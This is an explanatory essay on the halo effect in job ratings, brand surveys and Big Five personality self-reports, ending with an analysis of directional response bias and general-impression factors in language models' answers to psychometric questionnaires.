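Employers use supervisors' ratings to decide on pay, promotion and training. If a supervisor marks a worker down on punctuality because of a poor general impression, the worker may be given the wrong training. Researchers in personnel psychology therefore spent much of the twentieth century trying to measure and reduce halo. In *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), the psychologist William Cooper traced halo to several sources besides a general impression, including too small a sample of the worker's behaviour and vague rating categories.

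By the 1990s, some researchers doubted that they had been measuring the right thing. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, who proposed the moratorium on halo indices, concluded that every major element of the view that had dominated the field was either wrong or problematic. That view held that halo error was common, came from the rater, inflated the correlations between ratings and did harm. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that researchers had not agreed on what halo was.

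Because an observed correlation mixes true and illusory halo, a supervisor who becomes better at telling workers apart might produce higher correlations. A researcher who treated high correlations as error would conclude that the supervisor's ratings had become less accurate.

#### When ratings correlate too little

Researchers can miss a halo even when they know how strongly the real attributes correlate. In several studies where they knew this, the ratings correlated less strongly than the attributes did, which looks like a halo effect in reverse. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* explains how an ordinary halo can produce this result when the ratings are also inaccurate.

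Suppose that effort and accuracy really correlate at 0.8, but a supervisor judges both imprecisely, so each rating correlates at only 0.7 with the quality it is meant to measure. Without any halo, the two ratings would correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.39. If a general impression adds 0.20, the correlation rises to 0.59. Subtracting the real correlation from the observed one then gives 0.59 − 0.80 = −0.21, a "negative halo", even though the impression raised the correlation. To measure the impression's effect correctly, a researcher must compare 0.59 with 0.39, which requires knowing how accurate the ratings are.

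Reanalyses of two earlier data sets supported this explanation. One came from *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, the videotape experiment in which people overestimated the real correlation only when it was small. This pattern is expected from inaccurate raters, because inaccuracy can barely lower a correlation that is already close to zero, which leaves the effect of the general impression visible.

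#### Comparing one rater with two

When nobody knows the real correlations, researchers can compare ratings from the same person with ratings from different people. For example, ratings of productivity and cooperation might correlate at 0.60 when one supervisor gives both, but at only 0.25 when one supervisor rates productivity and another rates cooperation. Some of this drop occurs because supervisors disagree. If two supervisors' ratings of the same quality correlate at only 0.5, even two perfectly related qualities could correlate at no more than 0.5 across supervisors. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 corrects for this disagreement and gives 0.50. The single supervisor's correlation of 0.60 is 20% higher, probably because of halo, though this simple calculation ignores random error in that supervisor's ratings.

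The largest analysis of this kind, *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005), combined 90 years of studies that reported correlations between performance ratings. It estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. A real correlation of 0.45 would therefore appear as 0.60 in supervisors' ratings and 0.73 in colleagues'. Halo is substantial in both cases, but more than half of the observed correlation remains after removing it.

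After controlling for halo and three other kinds of measurement error, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones still found a general factor, which accounted for 60% of the variance in performance. This suggests that workers who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others. Thorndike was probably right that the correlations in the officers' ratings were too high, but the true correlations may still have been well above zero.

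The 60% figure depends heavily on the corrections. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a much lower figure from the same analysis, 27.4%, for the general factor in correlations between different raters before any correction. It also cites research from 2000 in which only 21% to 25% of the variance in ratings came from the person being rated. A general factor can therefore account for much of performance but much less of the ratings an employer sees.

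The cause of the remaining factor is also uncertain. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones write that halo specific to individual raters doesn't fully explain it, and that researchers have reached no consensus on what it means. General ability or conscientiousness could improve every part of a worker's performance, but a reputation known to all the supervisors would produce the same pattern in the ratings. Averaging several raters' judgements, which Harold Rugg recommended for army ratings in 1922, would not remove the effect of a shared reputation.

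### Liking a brand and rating its qualities

Consumer researchers met the same problem when they asked people about products. In the 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the makers of Wonder Bread of falsely advertising it as more nutritious than other white breads. Both sides agreed that some people believed this claim. The company argued that the belief came from a general liking for a well-known brand, not from its nutritional advertising. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, in *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, use the case to show why the source of a belief matters. If the company was right, people would have believed the bread was more nutritious even if no advertisement had mentioned vitamins.

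In 1975, marketing models generally assumed that people like a brand because of what they believe about its qualities. Neil Beckwith and Donald Lehmann pointed out that year that liking a brand could also change those beliefs. A person may rate a bread as nutritious because they like it, and a researcher may then conclude that they like it because they think it is nutritious.

Sonnier, Rutz and Ward (2023), in *Estimating the effect of brand beliefs on brand evaluations*, show that the consequence for such a conclusion depends on the kind of error in the ratings. A small example makes the point. Let real beliefs about nutrition and liking each have a variance of 1, and let a one-point increase in belief raise liking by 0.3. If each extra point of liking also adds half a point to the nutrition rating, a regression of liking on the rating gives

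$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5}{1 + 0.25 + 0.3} = \frac{0.8}{1.55} \approx 0.52,$$

which makes nutrition look much more important than it is. If the ratings instead contain random error with a variance of 1, the regression gives 0.3/2 = 0.15, and nutrition looks less important than it is. Halo and careless answering therefore distort the result in opposite directions, and a survey that contains both could give almost any answer in between.

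#### The average as a stand-in for the truth

To estimate how far liking distorts an individual's rating of a brand, Beckwith and Lehmann used the brand's average rating across all respondents as a stand-in for what the individual's rating would have been without that distortion. Johansson, MacLachlan and Yalch (1976), in *Halo Effects in Multiattribute Attitude Models*, objected that the data were inadequate for testing halo and had led to an unsuitable model. Joel Huber and William James identified a bias in the averages, which arises because some brands have more admirers than others.

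Suppose two breads are equally nutritious and both deserve a 4 on a 7-point scale. People rate a bread's nutrition one point too high if they like the bread and one point too low if they dislike it. If 80% of respondents like the first bread, its average is 4.6. If 30% like the second, its average is 3.6. A researcher who treats these averages as the true scores will find a one-point difference in nutrition that doesn't exist. The researcher will also underestimate the halo among people who like the first bread, because their ratings of 5 will appear only 0.4 too high. Comparing the two breads' ratings separately among people who like them and people who dislike them would show that the breads are equal.

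Estimates of halo also depend on the statistical model. Bemmaor and Huber (1978), in *Econometric Estimation of Halo Effect*, compared a model in which liking affects belief with one in which each affects the other. The two models gave significantly different estimates, and tests favoured the simpler, one-way model.

In a 1983 study, Morris Holbrook also allowed liking and beliefs to influence each other, but he varied the products' characteristics himself in a planned experiment. Sonnier and colleagues report that he found weaker mutual influence than most earlier work had, and that he suggested the large objective differences between his products might be the reason. This is plausible, because raters have less need of an overall impression when the differences are obvious. If so, results from artificial products with exaggerated differences may underestimate halo among real brands, which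 often differ very little.

Studies of the same type of product can also disagree. In a 1975 report on cars, owners with worse fuel economy also found their seats less comfortable, which is hard to explain without some general dissatisfaction. Two years later, William Moore and William James found very little halo when 34 students rated cars on qualities including fuel economy and comfort.

### The general brand impression

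Companies may want to measure a general impression even if it makes specific ratings less accurate. In *Brand equity*, Leuthesser, Kohli and Harich (1995) proposed using the size of the halo to measure brand equity, the extra value that a product gains from its name. They demonstrated the method with consumers' ratings of three kinds of common household product. If people rate a detergent highly even on qualities where it is no better than its rivals, the extra points indicate how much they favour the brand.

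In 2001, William Dillon and colleagues developed this idea into a model that splits every rating of a brand into a general brand impression, which affects the ratings of all the brand's attributes, and brand-specific associations, which cover what people associate with the brand on a particular attribute. For example, a car maker might score 6 for comfort, 6 for styling and 4 for economy, while its competitors score 4 on everything. A positive general impression could explain the generally high scores, and an unfavourable association with economy could explain why that score is no higher than the competitors'. Without the split, a manager might see the 4 as average and miss the specific weakness.

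Sonnier and colleagues raise two objections to the way Dillon's group used the components. The group first estimated them and then used them to explain liking as if they were exact measurements, which adds error. It also treated the general component as a cause of liking, whereas in the usual account of halo, liking influences the ratings of specific attributes.

Their own data show how severe the problem can be. Consumers rated three luxury car brands on four functional qualities and four hedonic ones (qualities to do with pleasure). The scores for the two groups had a correlation above 0.80, which left little independent information about either. The researchers used a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on both a general factor and a specific one. In simplified form, consumer $i$'s underlying answer to item $k$ is

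$$x_{ik} = a_k + w_k G_i + c_k s_i + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

where $a_k$ is the item's average, $G_i$ is the general dimension, $s_i$ is the functional or hedonic dimension to which the item belongs, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is noise. The loadings $w_k$ and $c_k$ express how closely the item follows each dimension. The model estimates liking at the same time and allows it to correlate with $G_i$.

After this adjustment, the estimated effects of specific beliefs on liking were smaller but still positive and statistically significant, so the specific answers still carried some information despite the high correlation. But $G_i$, like any general factor, may also contain a habit of choosing high numbers, or a rule of thumb such as judging every other quality by the car's styling. Its correlation with liking helps narrow down what it contains, because a habit of choosing high numbers on the belief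 items has no obvious connection with liking one brand more than another. This helps less if people have the same habit when they report their liking.

### Differences between raters

All these estimates describe groups of people, and individuals may differ greatly in how much they rely on an overall impression. Thorndike's figures suggest this, since ratings of physique and intelligence correlated at 0.51 for one judge and at an average of 0.31 for three others. Beckwith and colleagues expected halo to vary between consumers and recommended analysing each consumer individually until researchers understood the effect better.

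They also listed conditions that might increase halo, such as popular products and vague or subjective attributes. The evidence was often inconsistent. Barbara Koltuv found in 1962 that halo decreased as raters became more familiar with what they were rating, but a later study of 14 students choosing locations did not find this. Beckwith and Lehmann found a slight, non-significant tendency toward less halo on important attributes, although one might expect more because these attributes contribute most to overall liking. In a 2003 study of customer satisfaction, Jochen Wirtz added the purpose of the rating, the number of attributes and the customer's involvement to the possible influences.

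A correlation calculated across all raters can be misleading when the raters differ. Suppose half the respondents in a survey rely entirely on an overall impression and give the same rating for comfort and economy, so their two ratings correlate perfectly. The other half judge each quality separately, and their ratings are uncorrelated. If both halves have the same average and spread of ratings, the correlation in the combined sample will be 0.5. A researcher might wrongly conclude that every respondent's answers contain a moderate halo.

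Joachim Büschken, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby proposed a model of satisfaction surveys in 2013 that allows for two kinds of respondent. Some evaluate each attribute separately, and others answer every question from an overall impression. The model uses the pattern of correlations to estimate which kind each respondent is likely to be. Only the first group's answers can help a company decide which improvements would raise satisfaction.

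The second group is not necessarily a permanent type of person. Murphy and Anhalt found in a laboratory study that halo errors were unstable when raters saw new behaviour, and they also found very low stability in real ratings of teachers. The same person might answer carefully about a car they drive every day but rely on a general impression for a bread they have never bought.

### What the designs can separate

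Nisbett and Wilson's experiment provides the clearest evidence that an impression can change specific ratings, because the instructor looked the same in both interviews. But the size of the effect depends on how warm and how cold he acted, so the experiment doesn't measure how much halo there is in everyday ratings of teachers. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones estimated halo in everyday ratings, but their results would still count a reputation shared by all the raters as performance. The models of brand ratings can separate what is common to all the answers from what is specific to a few, but they don't show what causes the common part.

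An experiment could overcome much of this by varying both the impression and the attribute. If Nisbett and Wilson had also recorded the instructor with a weaker accent, in both the warm and the cold role, they could have compared how much his manner and his accent each affected the accent ratings. A large effect of manner and a small effect of accent would have meant that the ratings mostly reflected listeners' general impression of him. If both effects were large, the ratings would still have been useful for comparing the accents of speakers whom listeners liked equally.

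## Halo in people's ratings of themselves

Psychologists have argued about halo in self-ratings mainly over questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits.

### Five traits and one factor

People's scores on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness correlate, although psychologists long treated these traits as separate dimensions that should be largely unrelated. Scoring neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, makes a high score desirable on all five. With this scoring, all ten correlations between the traits are positive in one sample that Musek (2017) reports in *The General Factor of Personality*, ranging from 0.01 for agreeableness and openness to 0.44 for agreeableness and emotional stability, with an average of 0.23.

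Janek Musek drew attention to this pattern in 2007, using three samples and three different questionnaires. He extracted one dimension from the five scores and called it the general factor of personality, or the "Big One". Revelle and Wilt's 2010 talk *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, which became a 2013 article, reports the size of this factor in Musek's samples. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 50%, 42% and 45% of the variance.

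These percentages sound larger than they are. Even if the five traits were completely unrelated, each would supply a fifth of the variance, so the first component would account for 20%. If every pair of traits has the same correlation $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1+4r}{5},$$

so a share of 42% requires a correlation of only 0.28, and a share of 50% requires 0.38.

The pattern is well established. Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), in *The General Factor of Personality*, combined 212 samples totalling 144,117 people and found support for a general factor and for two narrower ones, which John Digman had named alpha and beta in 1997. Alpha, or stability, links agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and beta, or plasticity, links extraversion and openness. Psychologists disagree about whether the general factor is a real trait or mostly people's evaluation of themselves.

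### The case for a real trait

Supporters of the first view include Musek, Philippe Rushton, Paul Irwing and Dimitri van der Linden. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, interpret the factor as social effectiveness, which they consider almost the same as emotional intelligence. Someone who understands and manages emotions well will tend to be calmer, friendlier and more reliable. Of two people equally prone to anxiety by temperament, the one who handles it better will score lower on neuroticism. One ability could therefore improve scores on all five traits.

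Their main evidence is that the factor predicts outcomes other than self-ratings. They cite studies that link it to job performance, leadership, social status and objectively measured delinquency. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Pelt and colleagues, extraversion correlated at 0.15 with job performance, but at −0.01 after the researchers removed the general factor. Extraversion therefore predicted performance only because of what it shared with the other traits.

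This is good evidence that the factor contains something real. An employee's flattering self-image can't directly enter a supervisor's rating, although that rating may have a halo of its own, and delinquency records avoid both problems. But a factor can predict behaviour even if it consists mostly of self-praise. Suppose 20% of its variance is social effectiveness, which correlates at 0.4 with job performance, and the rest is unrelated to performance. The factor will still correlate with performance at $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.18. A good opinion of oneself might also improve performance, for example by helping a salesperson persist after a refusal.

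Musek also controlled for people's scores on a measure of social desirability. The average correlation between the traits fell only from 0.23 to 0.20, and he concluded that socially desirable responding does not explain the factor. However, he shares McCrae and Costa's view that social desirability scores probably reflect real differences between people. If so, the small fall can't show how much bias the correlations contain.

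### How general is the general factor?

William Revelle and Joshua Wilt object to the way supporters measured the general factor. They built two sets of six items, each with an average correlation of 0.30 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72. In the first set, every pair of items correlated at 0.30. The second had two groups of three items, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and zero between them. The first principal component accounted for 42% of the variance in both sets, the same share as in one of Musek's samples, even though the second set had no general factor.

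Revelle and Wilt recommend a different measure, omega hierarchical, which is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. If $g_j$ is the loading of item or scale $j$ on that factor, then

$$\omega_h = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j g_j\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{total score})}.$$

It equals 0.72 for the first set and 0 for the second. It averaged 0.38 across eight personality data sets that Musek, Rushton and Irwing had used, and 0.73 across five sets of mental ability tests, where a general factor is much better established.

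Some of the larger figures in this literature describe only the variance in intermediate factors. In an analysis of 6,412 people, Rushton and Irwing reported that the general factor explained 54% of the variance in stability and plasticity, which they called the reliable variance. It explained only 16% of the variance in the trait scores. A general factor can also reflect mostly one scale. In *A general factor of personality in the Comrey Personality Scales* (2009), Rushton and Irwing reported a general factor for a questionnaire used in multicultural settings. Flexibility loaded 0.95 on it, and the next highest loading was 0.49, for open-mindedness.

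With only five trait scores, the estimated size of the general factor depends heavily on the analyst's choices. For a Pakistani sample, Musek's table gives an omega hierarchical of 0.64 with three intermediate factors but 0.32 with two. Revelle and Wilt show that even an analysis with two intermediate factors does not determine the size. In their example, general factors with omegas of 0.09 and 0.41 fitted the same data equally well.

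They also object that reversing scales can create the appearance of a general factor. They simulated 24 items spaced evenly around a circle, which represents two independent dimensions and no general factor. When they reversed half of the items, all 24 pointed towards the same side of the circle, and omega hierarchical rose from 0 to 0.72. This is a serious problem if researchers keep reversing scales until the scales all point the same way. It matters less for the Big Five, because desirability determines in advance which way each trait should point.

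Musek replies that the true correlations are probably higher than the published ones, because developers of Big Five questionnaires removed many items that related to more than one trait. Higher correlations would make the general factor stronger, but an item may relate to several traits because it is strongly evaluative, so a stronger factor could still be a halo effect. Revelle and Wilt's criticism doesn't settle the question either, because a weak general factor can be real.

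### Ratings by oneself and by others

Ratings from other people provide a better test. If kind people really are more conscientious, friends should tend to give higher conscientiousness ratings to people who rate themselves as kind. If the correlation comes only from people's favourable views of themselves, it should disappear when friends rate their conscientiousness.

The formula for a single answer can include the rater. Let $x_{ijp}$ be the rating that rater $p$ gives person $i$ on trait $j$, measured from the average and scored in the desirable direction. Leaving out response bias,

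$$x_{ijp} = a_j t_{ij} + e_j g_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ijp},$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the person's standing on the trait, $a_j$ is how strongly ratings follow it, $g_{ip}$ is this rater's general impression of the person, and $e_j$ is the evaluative loading. If all the variables are standardised and two raters' impressions are unrelated to each other and to the traits, the correlations between ratings of traits $j$ and $k$ are

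$$r_{\text{same rater}} = a_j a_k \rho_{jk} + e_j e_k, \qquad r_{\text{different raters}} = a_j a_k \rho_{jk}.$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the real correlation between the traits. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves $e_j e_k$, the part that comes from one rater's impression. A single self-report gives a researcher only the sum, and factor analysis of the same answers cannot separate its two parts without further assumptions.

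Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, used this reasoning to combine Thorndike's halo with Digman's alpha and beta. In their halo-alpha-beta model, alpha and beta account for real connections between traits, while each rater has a separate halo factor that affects all five of their ratings. If a person and a friend both rate that person on the Big Five, their ten ratings have 45 correlations. Five are between the two raters' ratings of the same trait and measure their agreement. Another 20 are between one rater's rating of one trait and the other rater's rating of a different trait, and these provide the evidence for alpha and beta. The last 20 are between different traits within one rater's ratings. If these are higher than alpha and beta can explain, the two halo factors account for the excess.

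Anusic and colleagues tested the model in four studies. In the first, four analyses of ratings by several raters showed that raters agreed moderately on alpha and beta, whereas halo was mainly unique to each rater. In the second, the halo factor in self-ratings correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias. In the third, halo was more closely related to people's self-esteem than to their self-ratings on the Big Five. The researchers concluded that halo reflects an overly positive view of oneself and is more than a habit in how people fill in questionnaires. In the fourth, halo remained stable when people answered again a short time later.

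#### The size of the rater's halo

A meta-analysis by Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012), which Leising and colleagues summarise, combined 45 samples with both self-ratings and ratings by others. Ratings of different traits by the same informant correlated at 0.16 on average. The correlation was 0.04 when two informants each rated a different trait, and 0.03 when one of the ratings was a self-rating. By the formula above, the informant's impression contributes 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, which corresponds to an evaluative loading of about 0.35 if the loadings are equal.

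The subtraction assumes that a rater's remaining errors on different traits are unrelated. A more cautious calculation corrects for disagreement between raters, as in the studies of job performance. If two informants' ratings of the same trait correlated at 0.5, the 0.04 would become 0.08, which is still only half of 0.16. Biesanz and West (2004), in *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, reached a similar result with self, peer and parent ratings. They found moderate correlations between people's self-reported traits, but no evidence that different traits correlated across types of informant.

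An average like this hides large differences between items. *What lurks beneath the Big Five* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index by Ulrich Schimmack, a co-author of the halo-alpha-beta model, analysed how 857 people in Oregon described themselves on 30 narrow traits. Loadings on an evaluative factor averaged 0.30 in absolute size, but competence loaded 0.66, depression −0.69 and excitement-seeking only 0.03. Evaluation would therefore contribute 0.66 × (−0.69), or about −0.46, to the correlation between competence and depression, but only 0.02 to the correlation between competence and excitement-seeking. Modesty loaded −0.33 even though it is generally considered a virtue, presumably because people who think highly of themselves are less inclined to call themselves modest.

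These figures depend more on assumptions than Chang's do, because all the answers were self-ratings. Schimmack assumed that the Big Five are independent, so a real correlation between them could count as evaluation. He also adjusted the model until it fitted the data, and acknowledges that other models might also fit.

#### Objections to the comparison

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that many studies with several raters make the general factor disappear artificially. Researchers in these studies account for agreement between raters on each of the Big Five before they look for agreement on the general factor. Since a real general factor would appear through the five traits, this removes part of the agreement they are looking for. Van der Linden and colleagues prefer to calculate one general score from the self-ratings and another from someone else's ratings, and they cite studies in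 which the two overlapped substantially.

But such scores can overlap even if there is no general factor. Suppose the five traits are independent, two raters agree at 0.5 about each of them, and each rater's private halo adds 0.2 to every correlation between that rater's own ratings. If the general score is the sum of the five ratings, its variance is 5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9 for each rater. The covariance between the raters' scores is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because the raters agree about each trait, so the scores correlate at 2.5/9, or about 0.28. A real general factor has to produce correlations between one rater's view of one trait and another rater's view of a different trait. Chang and colleagues found that these correlations averaged only 0.03 and 0.04. They are simple correlations, so they can't be low because a statistical model controlled for too much.

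Comparing self-ratings with a friend's ratings can still underestimate halo, because it misses any impression the two people share, just as comparing supervisors misses a shared reputation. It can also overestimate halo. People know things about themselves that their friends don't, such as how much they worry in private and how often they put off work. If these habits really go together, the connection can be mistaken for halo because it appears only in the self-ratings.

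Other people's ratings also show halo. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality* compared self-ratings with ratings by others in 12 samples and found that traits tended to correlate more strongly with each other when others did the rating. For neuroticism and agreeableness, the correlation was −0.43 in peer ratings and −0.29 in self-ratings. A friend's ratings are therefore useful to compare with self-ratings, but they are a poor standard for judging whether the self-ratings are accurate.

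The status of alpha and beta is also uncertain. In *When personality psychologists are high* (2019), Schimmack calls the model a compromise and says the higher-order factors were hard to identify. He later suggested that such factors may arise because Big Five scales are impure. If some agreeableness items also measure neuroticism, the two scales will correlate even when different people fill them in.

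Much of the general factor in self-ratings is probably evaluation, based on evidence from several raters. The factor also became smaller when studies reworded items more neutrally, which supports this interpretation. However, its links with delinquency and job performance are good reasons to think that some of it is real. Researchers have not settled the question, and some still treat the factor as a trait in its own right.

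### A second rater for a language model

A language model answering a questionnaire about itself is also giving a self-report, so the same ambiguity applies. Running the questionnaire again does not add a second rater, since a general impression can be present in every run. Asking the model to describe itself "as an outside observer" does not add one either, because the answers still come from the same model and may rely on the same impression.

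A second rater, either a person or another language model, would have to judge what the model does, for example by rating its honesty and patience from transcripts of its conversations. Researchers would need to repeat this for many models, because the method compares correlations across models. Suppose that across 40 models, self-rated honesty correlates at 0.50 with self-rated patience but at only 0.10 with the second rater's patience ratings. That would suggest a halo in the self-reports, provided that the second rater's patience ratings are accurate enough to show a real connection. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the two sets of patience ratings agree. If they don't, the correlation of 0.10 may mean only that one of them measures patience badly.

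The judge's ratings will have their own halo effect, so it would be better for one judge to rate honesty and a different judge to rate patience, each from separate conversations. After a correction for how far judges disagree, the correlation between their ratings would better estimate the real connection between the two traits.

It is harder to find a judge that is independent of the rated model than one that is independent of a rated person. Two models from one developer may have learned the same favourable description of the developer's products, and models from different developers may have been trained on the same praise of a famous chatbot. An impression shared by the judge and the rated model would look like a real connection between traits. Removing names from the transcripts would prevent the judge from relying on a named model's reputation, although the judge might still recognise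 the model's style. Researchers should also remove passages in which the model describes itself, since a judge that reads "I always try to be honest" may repeat the model's self-report.

Tests of behaviour can replace a judge where an objective score exists, such as the share of factual questions a model answers correctly. The tests must score each attribute separately, unlike Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, which used a single harmfulness score.

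## Correlations among models' answers to personality and survey questions

Models' answers can correlate simply because some models tend to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content. Researchers have to rule out this cause before treating a correlation as evidence of a general impression. Meyer and colleagues measured this directional response bias in 56 language models and found that it accounted for most of the differences between them.

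### Answers to opposite statements

Of the 56 models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO-300, a public personality inventory with 60 items for each of the Big Five traits, with each item in a fresh context. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people.

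Their test compares each respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items, $F$, with the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, $R$. Leaving out noise,

$$F = m + T + b, \qquad R = m - T + b.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $b$ is the response bias, and $T$ is the trait and the general impression combined, which reverse keying cannot separate. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is

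$$\operatorname{Cov}(F,R) = \operatorname{Cov}(T+b,\; b-T) = \operatorname{Var}(b) - \operatorname{Var}(T).$$

The covariance is negative if respondents differ more in $T$ and positive if they differ more in response bias. If $T$ and $b$ are unrelated, $F$ and $R$ both have a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(b)$, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)-\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(T)},$$

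and the bias supplies a share of $(1+r)/2$ of the variance.

In people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. People who agreed more with statements like "I worry about things" agreed less with statements like "I keep my cool". In models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion, so models that gave higher numbers to one kind of statement also gave higher numbers to its opposite. By the formula above, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models but only 9% to 16% of those between people. Without the five models that gave every item the same number, the models' correlations still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74.

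Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. This comparison makes the models look a little better than they are, because random noise in one person's answers can look like bias. The forward-reverse correlations were weaker but still positive among the ten proprietary models, and Meyer and colleagues treat them as descriptive because the group is so small. The figures for the whole panel therefore describe small open models better than the most capable chatbots.

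### Consistency without a trait

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some of these tasks ask for choices between lotteries. Labeling the risky option A in some problems and B in others is the equivalent of reverse keying, because a model that picks B regardless of content will then choose the risky lottery in some problems and the safe one in others.

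Together with the Big Five scales, this made 29 instruments, some with no reverse-keyed items and some with half. Among the models, the higher an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less its items correlated with each other (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. The relation was much weaker in people (r = −0.41), whose answers remained consistent on balanced instruments.

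The formula for a single answer explains this pattern. After the researcher reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, a forward item contains $T + b$ and a reverse item contains $T - b$. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(b)$, and two with opposite keying have a covariance of $\operatorname{Var}(T)-\operatorname{Var}(b)$. On a scale with $k$ items, half of them reverse-keyed, the average over all pairs is

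$$\operatorname{Var}(T) - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{k-1}.$$

Response bias therefore raises the consistency of a one-sided scale but slightly lowers that of a balanced one, which can make alpha negative. Any consistency on a balanced scale must come from $T$. A strong general impression would have made the items of the balanced personality scales agree, so the near-zero correlations are evidence against both a strong impression and strong traits.

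The result held for all ten ways of presenting the questions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Language models often misread negated statements, but this did not explain the result either. When Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the forward-reverse correlations changed by at most 0.08.

### How much room remains for a general impression

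The response bias runs in both directions and does not depend on the items' content, so it is not a favourable impression. Socially desirable answers and most of any general impression count towards the trait estimate instead. The exception is a pair of opposite items that both sound good, such as Peabody's "cautious" and "bold", because a favourable impression would raise the answers to both and look like response bias.

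If such pairs are rare in the inventory, trait and general impression together account for only 10% to 19% of the stable differences between models. That is an upper limit for the impression, but it doesn't show how that share divides between impression and trait. Suppose that bias supplies 85% of the variance on every scale, and impression and trait supply the other 15%. The forward-reverse correlation is then +0.70 however the 15% is divided. The division does affect how strongly two unrelated traits correlate in balanced scores, where the bias cancels out. They would correlate at 10/15, or 0.67, a severe halo effect, if the 15% consisted of 10 points of impression and 5 of trait, but at only 0.13 if it consisted of 2 points of impression and 13 of trait.

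Correlations among the five trait estimates would help to distinguish these cases, but the article does not report them. Other researchers can calculate them from the cleaned answers, which Meyer and colleagues have made public. Half the difference between the forward and reverse averages would be a better trait score for this purpose than an ordinary scale score, which still contains some bias when the keying is uneven. The neuroticism scale, for example, has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, which leaves a tenth of the bias in the average. Once neuroticism scores are reversed, positive correlations of similar size among all ten pairs of traits would suggest a general impression, although real connections between the traits could also produce them.

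A favourable impression shared by all the models would appear in the average trait estimates, not in the correlations. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the models cluster near the midpoint on every trait, which is evidence that the panel as a whole doesn't describe itself in strongly favourable terms. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 described themselves in desirable terms, because most of the 56 models are much smaller and a few large chatbots have little effect on the overall pattern.

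### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

If a general impression shapes models' answers, their scores on questionnaires about different subjects should also correlate. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, values, mental health and other subjects. They sent one item per request and did not tell the model whether to answer as itself or as a person. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

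To find out what this component meant, the researchers had three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, rate 300 of the items on several qualities, including how desirable it would be to endorse them and how much they described a person's inner life. For 289 items, the researchers could compare these ratings with how strongly the models' answers correlated with the component. Models with high scores on the component tended to give lower answers to desirable items and higher answers to items about inner life. The correlations across items were −0.385 for desirability and 0.225 for inner life. When the researchers analysed all the rated qualities together, desirability still had the stronger relationship with the component (−0.41 against 0.23, in standardised units).

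Plisiecki and colleagues named the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpreted it as a mixture of willingness to claim human experience and socially desirable responding. A general impression would produce the second part, because models that describe themselves more favourably should do so in many questionnaires. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the end associated with desirable answers, and Command-R7B, a small model from Cohere, was at the other end. But the rated qualities together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items in how they related to the component. The two interpretations are also hard to separate for items such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", because a model that agrees is both describing itself unfavourably and claiming to have feelings.

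Directional response bias may also account for part of the component. The researchers weighted items by how the models' answers correlated, not by the questionnaire's own keying. If a habit of choosing high numbers caused most of the correlations within a questionnaire, the questionnaire's score would largely measure that habit.

The same problem affects another test of the link with human experience. Plisiecki and colleagues had the models answer again as a typical human, which made the models disagree much less on some items. The researchers then averaged the original answers to those items, giving more weight to items where disagreement had fallen most. This average correlated at 0.864 with the component. But they did not reverse any answers before averaging, so a habit of choosing high numbers would also have raised the average.

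Response bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some items on impulsivity, worry and loneliness had strong negative correlations with the component. But the result would be more convincing if the researchers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items and still found the component.

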